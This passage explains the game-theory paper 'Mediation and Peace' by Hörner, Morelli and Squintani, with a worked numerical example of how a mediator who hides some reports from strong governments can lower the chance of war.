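A mediator can make war less likely in the case of the strong and weak governments, but cannot guarantee peace. *Mediation and Peace* (Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who hears each side in private and then makes a proposal that either side may reject. It finds that this mediator can do as well as an arbitrator who can enforce a decision, provided the mediator sometimes keeps a strong side from learning that its opponent is weak.

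Here is an example using the numbers above (the calculation is not from their paper). The mediator privately asks each government whether it is strong, then follows these rules.

| Reports | Mediator's proposal |
|---|---|
| Both weak | an even split |
| One strong, one weak | 0.68 for the strong side in 7 cases out of 9, otherwise an even split |
| Both strong | an even split in 1 case out of 3, otherwise no proposal, and they fight |

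A strong government that knew its opponent was weak would expect 0.68 from war and reject anything less. But when the mediator proposes an even split, there is a 60 percent chance that the opponent is also strong. The strong government's expected payoff from war is then 0.6 × 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.50, the same as it gets from the split, so it has no reason to reject the proposal.

Neither type gains by lying. A weak government expects 0.43 whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong, and a strong one expects 0.53 either way. War occurs in one sixth of disputes (about 17 percent). If the mediator read both reports aloud, a strong government would always demand 0.68 from a weak one, and weak governments would have more to gain by claiming to be strong. To keep them honest, the mediator would have to let more pairs of strong governments fight, and war would occur in about 21 percent of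 disputes.

The mediator also has to accept some wars that both sides would like to avoid. After the mediator makes no proposal, each government knows that the other is strong, and both would prefer an even split to fighting. But the mediator cannot return with that offer every time, because weak governments would then claim to be strong. A last-minute offer fails in Slantchev and Tarar's model for the same reason.
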